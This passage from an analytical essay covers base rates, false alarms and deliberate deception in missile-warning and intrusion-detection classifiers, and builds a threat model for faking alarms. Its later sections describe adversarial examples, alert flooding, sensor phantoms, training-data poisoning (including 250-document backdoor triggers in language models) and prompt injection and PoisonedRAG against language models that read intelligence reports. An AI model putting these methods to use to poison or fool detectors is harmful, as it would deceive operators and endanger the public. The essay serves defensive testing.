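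Axelsson then imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, would give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could raise a false alarm on only about one harmless record in 100,000. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms would be real. The hit rate matters much less. At the stricter false alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be real if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for such a detector is its ability to suppress false alarms.

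In the published tests that Axelsson reviewed, several detectors produced between ten and a thousand times too many false alarms, though the best came close to the standard. Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around one in 100, and that rates of one in 1,000 were rare. Erbacher, of the US Army Research Laboratory, calculated that if a detector with a rate of 0.37% judged each packet of data separately on a network that received 2.5 terabytes a day, it would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst checked 12 alerts an hour, every shift would need nearly 37,000 analysts.

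### An example from missile warning

A missile warning system examines far fewer events than a network detector, but the attacks it looks for are also far rarer. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,622 conferences at American command posts in 1979, of which 1,544 were routine missile display conferences and 78 were held to evaluate possible threats to North America.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a classifier examines 1,622 events a year and that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. The classifier detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 10,000. The calculation then goes as follows:

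- In 1,000 years, the system would examine 1,622,000 events and see one attack, so the odds that any one event is an attack are about 1 to 1,622,000.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.0001, or 9,900.
- After an alarm, the odds are 9,900 to 1,622,000, or about 1 to 164.

An alarm is therefore about 0.6% likely to be real. Counting alarms gives the same answer, because the classifier would raise a false alarm about once every six years and a true one about once every thousand years.

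The real system of 1979 and 1980 probably did worse than this imaginary classifier. Over 18 months, the command posts held 3,850 display conferences and all four of the period's threat assessment conferences. If each of the four counts as a false alarm, the rate is about one per 960 events, and an alarm would be only 0.06% likely to be real. The comparison is rough because the alarms caused by the failed chip and the simulated attack did not start with anything a sensor had detected.

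The number of events also changes. The first half of 1980 had 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats, more in total than all of 1979. At that pace, the same classifier would raise almost three times as many false alarms a year. Attacks would be no more likely, so the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 0.6% to 0.2%. More sensitive sensors could have the same effect if they send the classifier more harmless events and its false alarm rate per event stays the same.

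The classifier is almost always right when it does not raise an alarm, but this is not evidence of quality, because a program that never raised an alarm would also be right about every event in 999 years out of 1,000. Erbacher therefore calls accuracy (the share of all events that a program classifies correctly) "completely irrelevant" to real-world cybersecurity. Accuracy includes correct classifications of the enormous number of harmless events that nobody needed help with.

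### Test results and real base rates

Developers often test classifiers on data with far more attacks than the real world contains. Erbacher mentions one intrusion dataset in which 40% of the samples were attacks. A score that is well calibrated on such data will be much too high in real use.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a correction for this. In odds form, it divides the odds in the classifier's score by the base-rate odds in the training data, then multiplies by the base-rate odds in actual use. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and it gives a new event a score of 0.9999, or odds of 9,999 to 1. With the base rate from the missile example, the corrected probability of an attack is about 0.6%.

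The correction works only if attacks and harmless events each look as they did in training and only their proportions have changed. A deceiver violates this condition by adding harmless events that look like attacks.

The term "false alarm rate" also causes confusion. Erbacher found published papers that use it for the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, the share of alarms that are false, and even the share of attacks that the detector misses. In the missile example, the rate is 0.01% by the first definition and 99.4% by the second. Anyone who buys a classifier should ask for the raw counts.

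### How deception limits the evidence

Engineers can raise the likelihood ratio with a better classifier, or with a second sensor whose errors are independent of the first's. But if deception is possible, no amount of this kind of evidence would make an attack certain.

Suppose that a share *d* of all non-attack events is deception that reproduces the evidence of an attack perfectly. Let *q* be the probability that a real attack produces this evidence. A perfect deception produces it with the same probability, so across all non-attack events its probability is at least *d* × *q*. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most *q* divided by *d* × *q*:

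likelihood ratio ≤ 1/*d*

If *d* is one in a million, the likelihood ratio is at most a million. In the missile example, this limits the odds of an attack to 1,000,000 to 1,622,000, a probability of about 38%. This limit holds even if twenty sensors agree and the classifier's score is 0.9999999, because by assumption a perfect deception would produce the same result.

If one event in a million is a perfect deception, 1,622 events a year would produce one perfect deception every 617 years, compared with one attack every 1,000 years. Once the evidence is good enough to exclude every accident, the number of harmless events no longer matters, and the remaining question is whether an attack or a perfect deception has happened. An officer could be 99% sure of an attack only if attacks were at least 99 times as frequent as perfect deceptions.

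Deception this rare hardly affects the original example, where an alarm is still about 0.6% likely to be real, because accidental false alarms outnumber deliberate ones by about 100 to 1. As engineers eliminate accidental false alarms from causes such as sunlight and failed chips, deception accounts for a larger share of those that remain. It becomes the main limit on how far an alarm can be believed only after most of the accidental ones are gone.

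Accidental failures can impose a similar limit. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated what happens when witness after witness picks the same suspect from a police line-up. Based on experiments with simulated crimes, they assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed that one line-up in 100 is biased, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. After three witnesses, each further identification lowers that probability, because witnesses at a fair line-up disagree so often that long agreement suggests a biased one.

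Gunn and colleagues find the same idea in ancient Jewish law, which required acquittal when a court unanimously condemned a defendant to death. They recommend that systems with a decision threshold also have an upper threshold, above which the evidence is suspiciously consistent. A warning centre could use this to catch crude fakes whose data are cleaner than a real attack would usually produce. It would not catch a deceiver who also copied the noise, and a real attack might produce clean data. Evidence above the upper threshold therefore seems a better reason to check the equipment than to dismiss the alarm.

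### What if nobody knows the numbers?

One objection is that nobody knows *d* or the yearly chance of an attack. Axelsson admitted that even the probabilities in the network example were subjective. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) adds that the likelihood of an attack can change while a detector is running, and that an evaluation based on wrong estimates may have little value.

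The problem is worse for nuclear attack. Sixty years without an attack would be surprising if the yearly chance were 1 in 20 or higher, but it is only weak evidence that the chance is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100. Sixty years without a known deception would tell us just as little about *d*. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters. Each cell gives the highest probability of attack that any evidence could justify, assuming 1,622 events a year.

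| Yearly chance of attack | *d* = 1 in 100,000 | *d* = 1 in 1 million | *d* = 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 38% | 86% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 38% | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 6% | 38% |

The objection is right that nobody should brief a president on the basis of the 38% limit, because a tenfold change in either number moves it to 6% or 86%. If both numbers are wrong by a factor of ten in opposite directions, the limit could be 0.6% or 98%.

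But an officer who skips the calculation and takes a score of 99.99% at face value is still assuming, in effect, that perfect deception is thousands of times rarer than attack. The table also supports the conclusion that, whatever the exact numbers, only the ratio of attacks to deceptions matters once accidents are ruled out. In a crisis, an attack becomes more likely, but deception may too, since a deceiver would prefer to act when people are ready to believe an alarm. If both became a hundred times more likely, the limit would not change.

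It also helps to split *d* into how often someone tries to deceive the system and how often an attempt succeeds. The frequency of attempts is probably unknowable, but engineers can test how often attempts succeed and reduce that rate.

Gunn and colleagues do something similar for cryptography. Some security software has to check that a number supplied by a possible adversary is prime. Each round of a standard test accepts a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time, so enough rounds should make cheating practically impossible. But a stray error in the computer's memory could make the test accept everything, so the cheat's chance of success is at least the chance of such an error. For an ordinary computer that had run for a month, they estimated the chance of such an error at about 2^80 times the risk suggested by the mathematics of the test alone. They assumed the adversary was already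 cheating and asked how often the cheating would succeed, so they did not need to know how often people cheat.

Cárdenas and colleagues recommend a similar approach for intrusion detection. They argue that an intruder will start by violating whatever assumptions the detector depends on, so buyers should choose the detector that does best against the worst type of attack, even if another does better on average.

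### How costs set the threshold

Even a perfectly accurate probability does not settle whether to act. That also depends on the cost of each error. If correct decisions cost nothing, Elkan's rule for the threshold simplifies to:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a false alarm and a missed attack are equally bad, the system should act when the probability of an attack reaches 50%. If a missed attack is 999 times worse, it should act at 0.1%. It can therefore be right to act on a warning that is probably false. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. The same kind of calculation can include a third option, passing the case to another check.

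Engineers sometimes look for a measure that doesn't require them to decide how bad a missed intrusion is compared with a false alarm. One candidate is the share of alarms that are real, but Cárdenas and colleagues show that a detector can push this share towards 100% while detecting almost nothing. Others proposed a measure from information theory as an objective alternative, but Cárdenas and colleagues proved that it also gives weights to the two errors, only implicitly. For one detector, the setting that scored best on this measure missed about a third of intrusions and implied that a missed intrusion was roughly 70 times as bad as a false alarm. It is better to choose the weights openly, so that others can challenge them.

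In the missile example, an alarm with a 0.6% chance of being real justifies a response if missing an attack would be more than about 164 times as harmful as responding to a false alarm. Starting the bombers' engines in June 1980 probably met this test easily, since responding to a false alarm used some fuel and disrupted sleep, while a missed attack could have destroyed the bombers on the ground. Hart and Goldwater called the order "a prudent step" and stressed that many more decisions would have been needed before an attack. Responding to a false alarm does more harm if an adversary can see the bombers getting ready and prepares its own forces in return.

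Launching a missile is different because nobody can call it back. If starting a nuclear war by mistake is at least as bad as failing to retaliate before the enemy's missiles land, the threshold for launching is at least 50%. With *d* at one in a million, the probability of an attack can't exceed 38%, so no sensor data could justify a launch. With *d* at one in ten million, the limit is 86%, and some data could. These numbers are too uncertain to decide policy, but they show that launching on warning can be justified only if perfect deception is rarer than attack, and much rarer if the threshold is well above 50%.

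American officials had similar doubts about missile warnings during the Cold War. The National Security Archive (2019) published a study from around 1960 in which planners at the National Security Council called it "essential" to avoid launching missiles on a false warning. They considered bombers' ability to turn back an important advantage. In 1979, Odom opposed the new option of launching under attack because warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack.

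Supporters of launch on warning argued that the option could deter an attack, an effect the cost rule leaves out. In 1970, Harold Brown, later Carter's Secretary of Defense, thought the possibility of a launch on warning would make a Soviet strike on American missile silos "relatively risky and unattractive". If he was right, a high threshold could make an attack more likely, because an enemy would expect to destroy the silos before the United States responded. President Reagan's nuclear guidance directed planners not to rely irrevocably on launching on warning, but to leave the Soviets unsure whether it would happen.

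The argument from deterrence is weaker if enough weapons can survive a first strike, because a country that waits can still retaliate. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, reportedly said that the United States would never launch on warning while he held the job, even if that required 10,000 Minuteman missiles to make sure enough survived.

A more recent proposal would reduce the harm from both errors. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, support a policy called "decide-under-attack", which James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former NORAD commander, had proposed. A president who received a warning could order a delayed retaliation, then cancel it if the warning proved false. If the warning was real, the military would carry out the order even if the president was dead or cut off. The delay would also allow time for evidence that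 is much harder to fake, such as the impact of a warhead.

A delayed launch order is safer than an immediate launch only if a cancellation can get through. Falcone and colleagues admit that someone might fake an attack across several systems and then cut communications so that the president could not cancel. They reply that alternative channels would still work, since no real missiles would have hit anything. This is convincing about physical damage, but less so about an intruder capable enough to have faked the attack.

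### Theatre and strategic warning

Comparing the harm of a false alarm with the harm of a missed attack also explains why the US military accepts more false reports in theatre warning, which covers troops in a region, than in strategic warning of an attack on North America. A false theatre warning sends troops to shelter for a few minutes, while a missed missile may kill them, so the threshold should be low. Mistakes are also fairly easy to correct. According to Hayes, a unit that releases a false report must immediately send a cancellation message and announce the cancellation on a conference call.

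The base rates differ as well. Suppose that in a regional war, one event in 1,000 is a missile aimed at friendly troops. An alarm with the same likelihood ratio of 9,900 is then about 91% likely to be real, compared with 0.6% in the strategic example. The same satellite and classifier could produce both alarms. A commander could have good reason to trust the system in a regional war, but would be badly wrong to extend that trust to a warning of nuclear attack on North America.

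Each report therefore needs to reach the right users with the right label. Strategic Command's instruction counts it as an error to label a theatre missile as another class of early-warning event, or the reverse, because the label prompts certain actions at both the operational and strategic levels. A classifier that serves both groups of users would need a separate base rate and threshold for each, even if the underlying evidence was the same.

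Crews can also relax safeguards when war seems close. In peacetime, an operator at a theatre warning site must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. Saving a few seconds makes sense when missiles are more likely and troops have little time to take cover. But requiring only one action also makes an accidental release more likely, when other people are more inclined to believe the report.

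## Who would want a false alarm and how a classifier is made to give one

To test how often an attempt to fake an attack would succeed, engineers need a threat model of the deceivers the system has to withstand. It describes what they want, where they can interfere with the system, and how much they know about the classifier.

### Four aims

A deceiver's aim determines what a tester should measure:

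- A deceiver who wants to provoke a reaction needs officers to believe a single alarm, so the tester measures how often one fake gets through.
- Exhausting the operators takes volume. What matters then is how many false alarms an hour the fakes cause, compared with how many the crew can check.
- Someone preparing a real attack may want to discredit the system beforehand. The test has to continue after the false alarms end, to find out whether crews respond more slowly or engineers raise the threshold.
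- A false alarm can also draw attention away from something else, in which case the tester counts the real events that operators miss in the meantime.

In the early 1960s, the CIA caused false alarms on Soviet radars to find out how good the radars were. Poteat (2014), in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence*, recalls running the project, called PALLADIUM. The agency was developing a spy plane that it hoped would be almost invisible to radar, and it needed to know how small an aircraft Soviet operators could detect. Poteat's team received a radar's signal and sent it back after a delay. By changing the delay smoothly, they could make an aircraft of any size appear to fly along any path. The National Security Agency listened to Soviet communications to learn which of the false aircraft the operators had noticed.

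During the Cuban missile crisis, the team used a destroyer off Key West to make a false US fighter appear on Soviet radars, apparently about to fly over Cuba. Cuban fighters took off to intercept it, and the team kept the false aircraft just ahead of them. When a pilot radioed that he could see the aircraft and was about to shoot it down, the team switched the signal off. This account is one man's recollection half a century later. If it is accurate, the US government risked a false alarm during a nuclear crisis to collect technical data, and a trained pilot reported seeing an aircraft that did not exist.

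### Would a state fake an attack on its rival?

A ghost fighter is a much smaller provocation than a fake nuclear attack. The obvious reason not to fake a nuclear attack is that the rival might retaliate. Suppose the deceiver gains *G* if the trick works and loses *L* if the rival retaliates, which happens with probability *p*. The trick is worth trying only if

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

If the loss would be 10,000 times as large as the gain, the deceiver must be confident that the chance of retaliation is below about 1 in 10,000. Few governments know enough about a rival's procedures to be that confident.

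A state planning a first strike would have another reason for caution, since a false alarm would put the rival's forces on alert just when the attacker wanted them unprepared. It might instead cause false alarms months earlier, to teach crews to distrust their screens. But this tactic could lead the rival to improve its warning system, as NORAD did when it repaired several weaknesses after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

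A third party, whether a state or a group, has less to fear from causing a false alarm than a nuclear rival does, because the two nuclear powers would retaliate against each other. Its *L* may be small, provided that nobody finds out and the war does not spread. A third party would usually have less access to military sensors than a nuclear rival, so it would be more likely to use public data or fabricated reports. A threat model for strategic warning should include third parties even if the tester thinks that no nuclear power would risk causing a false alarm.

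Rivals themselves have more reason to cause false alarms in a regional war. They are already fighting, so a false warning adds little risk of retaliation, and the enemy loses hours of work while its troops take shelter.

Egypt's repeated mobilisations before it attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 look like an attempt to discredit a warning system. In *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a history for the CIA, Penney (2012) writes that President Anwar Sadat had "cried wolf" many times in the previous two years by threatening war if Israel would not agree to peace. Egyptian and Syrian manoeuvres near the front lines resembled the exercises of earlier years. Two days before the war, American intelligence agencies still thought a major outbreak unlikely.

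Sadat's earlier threats probably made the real attack harder to believe, though Penney lists other causes, such as the assumption that Arab leaders would not start a war they expected to lose. It is much less clear that Sadat made the threats for this purpose. According to an American estimate of May 1973, they were consistent both with preparing for war and with pressing for a settlement. There is better evidence of deception in the last few weeks before the attack, when CIA sources reported that the two armies would move their forces under the guise of training. But an exercise that conceals an attack makes a real threat look harmless, which is the opposite of a false alarm. The 1973 war therefore belongs in a threat model as evidence of how repeated alarms affect the people who receive them, not as a documented case of someone causing false alarms on purpose.

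### Warships that were not there

Large ships use the automatic identification system (AIS) to broadcast their identity and position by radio so that they can avoid collisions. Public websites collect the broadcasts. Between August 2020 and July 2021, nearly 100 American and European naval vessels appeared on AIS in places where they probably were not, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*. Analysts checked the AIS positions of 15 of these ships, from seven countries, against satellite images taken at the same time and found no ship at the stated positions. Some of the confirmed and suspected false tracks showed warships from NATO and allied countries entering Russian territorial waters.

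The most dangerous case came in June 2021. AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate sailing from Odessa to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while a live webcam showed both ships still in port. A few days later, HMS Defender did sail through waters that Russia claims off Crimea, and Russian forces said they had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. Global Fishing Watch points out that if the destroyer had not been broadcasting its true position, a false track could have placed it closer to shore.

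Whoever made the tracks took care to place most of them near ports and in busy waters, where warships normally broadcast. Analysts identified them from a pattern in the technical details of the messages, and because only receivers on land, not satellites, had picked them up. The source and the motive remain unknown. Anders Puck Nielsen, a naval analyst at the Royal Danish Defence College, told Euronews (2021) that the HMS Defender track was probably a message to the crews that someone was watching them. Global Fishing Watch suggests that other tracks may have been tests, or attempts to make people distrust the data. Two Russian warships also appeared in Ukrainian and Polish waters, so the choice of ships does not reveal who was responsible.

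In a similar case in November 2026, a tanker listed as "Khat Shekan", Persian for "Line Breaker", appeared on tracking websites as an Iranian ship passing the US blockade line in the Strait of Hormuz, according to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026). Within hours, the monitoring group TankerTrackers announced that no such tanker existed. A day after the signal appeared, President Trump threatened to sink any Iranian ship that tried to breach the blockade.

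Ships also falsify their own positions to hide, as the tanker Skipper probably did (SkyTruth, *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity*, 2026). A satellite image of empty water at the reported position can expose either trick, but an analyst cannot tell from it whether the ship is somewhere else or does not exist.

### Alert flooding

Alert flooding means setting off many false alarms on purpose to exhaust or discredit a warning system. The best-known early tools for it, Stick and Snot, exploited the way Snort, a free intrusion detector, compared network traffic with published descriptions of known attacks. The two programs read those descriptions and generated traffic to match. The FBI warned about Stick in March 2001, before its author had released it.

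Tedesco and Aickelin (2008), in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, write that a flood of false alerts can fill the sensor's storage, exceed the rate at which the sensor can send alerts, or hide a real attack among so many false ones that the analyst cannot find it. Snort's developers responded by making Snort ignore messages that did not belong to an established connection. A flooder then had to send at least three messages for each alert and find a computer on the protected network that would answer. But some real attacks consist of a single message, so Snort could not apply this rule to everything.

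Tedesco and Aickelin proposed a throttle that gives each type of alert an allowance, which refills at a fixed rate. The detector counts any alerts beyond the allowance instead of displaying them one by one. On a recorded flood of about 7,300 messages a second from a hacking competition, the throttle cut 300,741 alerts to 696. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2013) describes a stricter throttle that cut a similar number to 109. These tests measured how much the output fell, but not whether an analyst could still find a real attack inside the flood. A crude throttle might discard the one alert that matters, so the 2008 version tied the allowances to a map of the routes an intruder could take through the network.

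Hiring more analysts would not solve the problem. Tedesco and Aickelin argue that a team's output grows at best in proportion to its size, and more slowly if its members have to coordinate. An attacker can double the number of alerts far more easily than a defender can double the staff.

Later research treated the operators' attention as the target. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) gives the example of an attacker who makes repeated failed logins to a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The logins produce so many alerts that the operators overlook the temperature sensor. Huang and Zhu simulated operators whose performance depended on expertise and stress, and trained software to make some categories of alert less noticeable. This reduced the risk by up to 20% compared with showing everything. In the simulations, very destructive flooding became unprofitable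 for the attacker because the feints cost too much. Huang and Zhu based the simulated operators on published findings from psychology and did not test real crews.

A flood of false alarms can do damage that lasts after the flood ends. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were real attacks. Analysts who face such numbers write exclusions, which tell the detector to ignore certain files or programs. The paper examined a collection of detection rules and found that an attacker could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions that named a file location just by choosing the right file name. A deceiver who caused the right false alarms could therefore lead the defenders to create a blind spot, then attack through it.

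Engineers who retrain a missile classifier to ignore a recurring false alarm take the same kind of risk as the analyst who writes an exclusion, because an adversary could design a missile or a flight path to resemble what the classifier was trained to ignore. The risk exists even though nobody can show an infrared satellite 7,000 fake launches a second.

### Where deceivers get in and what they know

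A deceiver can interfere at four points, which require very different kinds of access. The examples are imaginary.

| Point of entry | What the deceiver needs | Example in missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | A way to put objects, light or radio signals in front of the sensor | A transmitter sends a radar the echo of a warhead that does not exist. |
| Data path | Access to hardware or software between the sensor and the display | Malicious software inserts a launch report at a ground station. |
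| Training data | Influence over the examples or labels from which the classifier learns | Mislabelled fires teach the classifier that a certain flicker means a missile. |
| Written or visual reports | A source that analysts or their software read | A fabricated video shows missiles leaving their silos. |

The deceiver's knowledge of the classifier matters as much as access. Someone who knows nothing about the classifier can imitate a real attack as closely as possible. Someone who can submit inputs and see the scores can try changes and keep those that raise the score. A deceiver with a copy of the classifier can calculate the best change directly and practise in private.

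Outsiders cannot query a military classifier directly, but this protects it less than it seems to. PALLADIUM learned how operators responded by listening to their communications. A deceiver might similarly watch whether aircraft take off, or train a substitute classifier on public data and hope that inputs that fool the substitute also fool the real one. Testers should therefore simulate deceivers with different levels of knowledge, including one with a full copy of the classifier, because secrecy can fail without the defender noticing.

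### Searching for a false positive

An adversarial example is a deceptive input that someone has computed or searched for so that a particular classifier errs. To cause a false alarm, the deceiver starts with a harmless input *x* and looks for the smallest change *δ* that lifts the threat score *s* above the threshold *t*:

minimise the size of *δ*, subject to *s*(*x* + *δ*) > *t*

A very simple classifier shows why a tiny change can be enough. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 with the standard logistic formula. An image of a forest fire that scores 0.02 has a total of −3.9. Reaching a threshold of 0.90 requires a total of 2.2, so the deceiver has to add 6.1.

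If the image has 10,000 pixels, brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the weights have an average size of 0.1, changing every pixel by 0.0061 in the right direction is enough, because the small effects add up. A person looking at the image would see no difference. Changing a single pixel of average weight, even from black to white, would add only 0.1.

Raising the threshold to 0.99 offers limited protection. The total must then reach 4.6, which increases the required change to each pixel only from 0.0061 to 0.0085, and the system misses more real missiles. Small changes can also accumulate in neural networks, though these are more complicated than this classifier. The same search can also shift a score without pushing it across the threshold, which damages calibration but leaves the decision unchanged.

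Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, searched for false positives in a different kind of warning system, software that reports when someone has altered a text to fool another program. A website might use a classifier to block hate speech and a detector to warn moderators of attempts to trick the classifier. RedHerring adds words to a text until the detector reports an attack, but keeps the classifier's answer correct. The moderators see a warning with no apparent cause and begin to distrust the detector. The search needs only the two programs' answers and confidence scores.

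Rusert tested three detectors on news stories and film reviews. In one test, a detector correctly cleared about 82% of the original news texts but only 31.5% of the altered ones. It therefore raised an alarm on 685 of every 1,000 altered texts, though the classifier still classified 673 of those correctly. On average across all the tests, the three detectors' accuracy fell by 39 to 62 percentage points.

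Three people then judged 120 texts with both programs' answers in front of them. They agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts from an ordinary attack and only 41% of the RedHerring texts. Three people are too few to measure trust precisely, and they often disagreed. The detector was arguably right about the RedHerring texts, since someone had altered them, but Rusert counts its warnings as false because the changes did no harm to the classifier. Operators might reason the same way and lose faith in a detector that had correctly detected tampering.

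Retraining one of the detectors on RedHerring texts recovered less than nine points of accuracy. A simpler defence checked the classifier's confidence before accepting a warning. It raised another detector's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary attacks from 96.8% to 88.9%.

### High confidence far from the training data

A deceiver may not need a careful search if the classifier is confident about inputs unlike any it was trained on. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, have this weakness. A ReLU network divides all possible inputs into regions and behaves like a linear classifier within each one. Multiplying an input by larger and larger values of *α* eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the total used to compute the score grows linearly with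 *α*.

Suppose a classifier's total for "missile" is 2*α* − 2, where *α* is the factor by which the input is scaled. As *α* rises from 1 to 4, the total rises from 0 to 6 and the score from 0.5 to 0.998, although the input has only become more unusual. Hein and colleagues showed that, under a mild condition, scaling an input up in almost any direction pushes confidence in some class towards 100%. Depending on the direction, that class could be "missile" or "harmless".

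This result is old for the field, but it follows from the mathematics of the network, so making the network larger does not remove it. In practice, the sensor's maximum reading limits how large an input can get. A tester can check how the classifier behaves up to that maximum, for example with flashes much brighter than any rocket motor in the training data.

### Phantom objects

Most of the public evidence on fake objects in the physical scene comes from research on self-driving cars. Many of these cars use lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to redirect the pulses, so that the sensor recorded an object where there was none. With six mirrors, the driving software Autoware classified the phantom as a vehicle with 74% confidence. The software also combined the false readings from successive scans, which made the phantom a lasting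 part of its map. Waiting to see whether an object persists therefore does not protect against this kind of fake. Other mirror arrangements hid a real obstacle, such as a traffic cone.

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested whether a car's perception software would detect a phantom object that appeared at the same place in its lidar and camera data. They inserted a matching image and cluster of lidar points into each of 400 recorded street scenes. Half of the phantoms were cars and half were pedestrians. The software reported the phantom in 342 scenes (85.5%), detecting 88% of the cars and 83% of the pedestrians.

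The threshold in this experiment was 0.5. Half of the pedestrian phantoms that passed it scored no more than about 0.56, so a slightly higher threshold would have rejected many of them, presumably along with some real pedestrians. The phantom cars had a median score of 0.79 and would have been harder to exclude.

A more important limit is that Khan and Hasan built no equipment and instead inserted the data that a successful attack would have produced. The 85.5% is therefore the chance that the software accepts a fake that has already reached both sensors intact. Outdoors, an attacker would have to aim at a moving car and hit both sensors within the same fraction of a second, despite sunlight and noise. If the attacker managed this in one attempt out of ten, the overall success rate would be below 9%.

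### Tampering with sensor data and training data

An intruder in the data path can raise a false alarm without fooling a sensor. *SpyChain* (2025) simulated malicious software on a small satellite whose programs all accepted one another's messages as genuine. The software could send any message, and its false data blended with the real data at the ground station. One false message reported a loss of pressure in the propellant lines and recommended that operators disable the thrusters.

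Machine learning can look for such tampering, with modest success so far. Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, altered copies of data from a test facility that reproduces parts of a sodium-cooled reactor. They ran 300 experiments with 15 kinds of tampering, five levels of severity and four detection methods. The average score was 0.656 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and the best method averaged 0.785. The mildest tampering was only 1% of full strength, which partly explains the low average. The researchers measured whether software detected the tampering, and did not try to provoke alarms about the reactor itself.

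Tampering with training data, known as poisoning, happens much earlier. Suppose a training set of 100,000 events contains five fires with a rare flicker. A deceiver adds 45 events with the same flicker and labels them as missiles. A classifier that fits the data well will give this flicker a missile score of about 0.9, because 45 of the 50 events with the flicker are labelled as missiles. The poisoned events make up less than 0.05% of the training set, so accuracy on ordinary events hardly changes and a routine test would probably miss them. Months later, the deceiver can set off an alarm by producing the flicker.

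In this example, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger made the models produce gibberish, which is easier to achieve than a convincing false alarm.

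*Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez et al., 2022) reports that teams at two American universities built working attacks on machine learning for nuclear reactors. Their methods included poisoning and flipping the labels of training examples, and they caused classifiers to mistake one kind of reactor event for another. The attacks were proof-of-concept prototypes, carried out on test systems to which the teams had full access.

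A deceiver might also poison a missile classifier without breaking into any system. If engineers retrain the classifier on events that the satellites observe, anyone who can stage an event can add to its training data. The crews' labels then become an important safeguard, because a staged fire does harm only if a person or program labels it as a missile, or if enough staged fires teach the classifier to ignore a real missile.

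### Fabricated reports and images

The software the Pentagon requested in September 2026 would combine sensor data with video and intelligence reports. If a language model reads those reports, a deceiver can try to fool it with false facts or instructions hidden in the text. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a simulated company network for testing language models that sort security alerts. The tests can place text in fields an attacker could write to, and they include harmless activity that resembles an intrusion. Staff responding to an incident, for instance, generate 20 to 70 suspicious-looking events in six data sources, so reacting to a false alarm could create evidence that seems to confirm it.

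False facts can be very effective when a model looks up documents before it answers. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Zou, Geng and colleagues wrote five false passages for each question they had chosen and added them to a database of millions of texts. The models then gave the answer the researchers wanted about 90% of the time. This figure may not hold for a current system with an unpredictable user, because the researchers knew the questions in advance and tested older models. However, a warning centre has some fairly predictable questions, such as "Is country X preparing to attack?"

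A fabricated image can have an effect even if people believe it only briefly. In May 2023, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on social media, and American share prices dipped before officials denied that anything had happened. A warning centre has better information than a stock trader but may have less time.

Software can also overstate the odds of an attack by counting copies of one fabrication as separate evidence. Suppose an analyst's software gives each report of a launch a likelihood ratio of 10. Three independent reports would multiply the odds of an attack by 1,000. If all three repeat the same fake, they should count as one report and multiply the odds by 10 at most. The false ship tracks could have caused this error, because the public websites that receive AIS data pass it on to other providers, and the same invented warship can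 turn up in several databases.

### From the laboratory to satellites and radars

There is little public evidence about deceiving infrared satellites and large radars, but attacks that work in the laboratory would probably succeed less often against them. Someone attacking a car's sensors can stand beside the road, while a satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres away. A fake launch would have to be as bright as a rocket motor and move like one for minutes. A launch may also cover few pixels, which leaves less room for attacks that make thousands of tiny changes to an image. The simplest way to fake an attack may be to launch a real rocket, since a harmless one alarmed the Russian warning system in 1995.

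Laboratory researchers keep their changes to an input small so that a person would not notice them, but a deceiver rarely needs to, because nobody inspects every hot spot that a satellite detects. A large, odd change works just as well if the software accepts it. The deceiver wants the change that takes the least effort, so a tester who tries only subtle changes will miss the easiest attacks.

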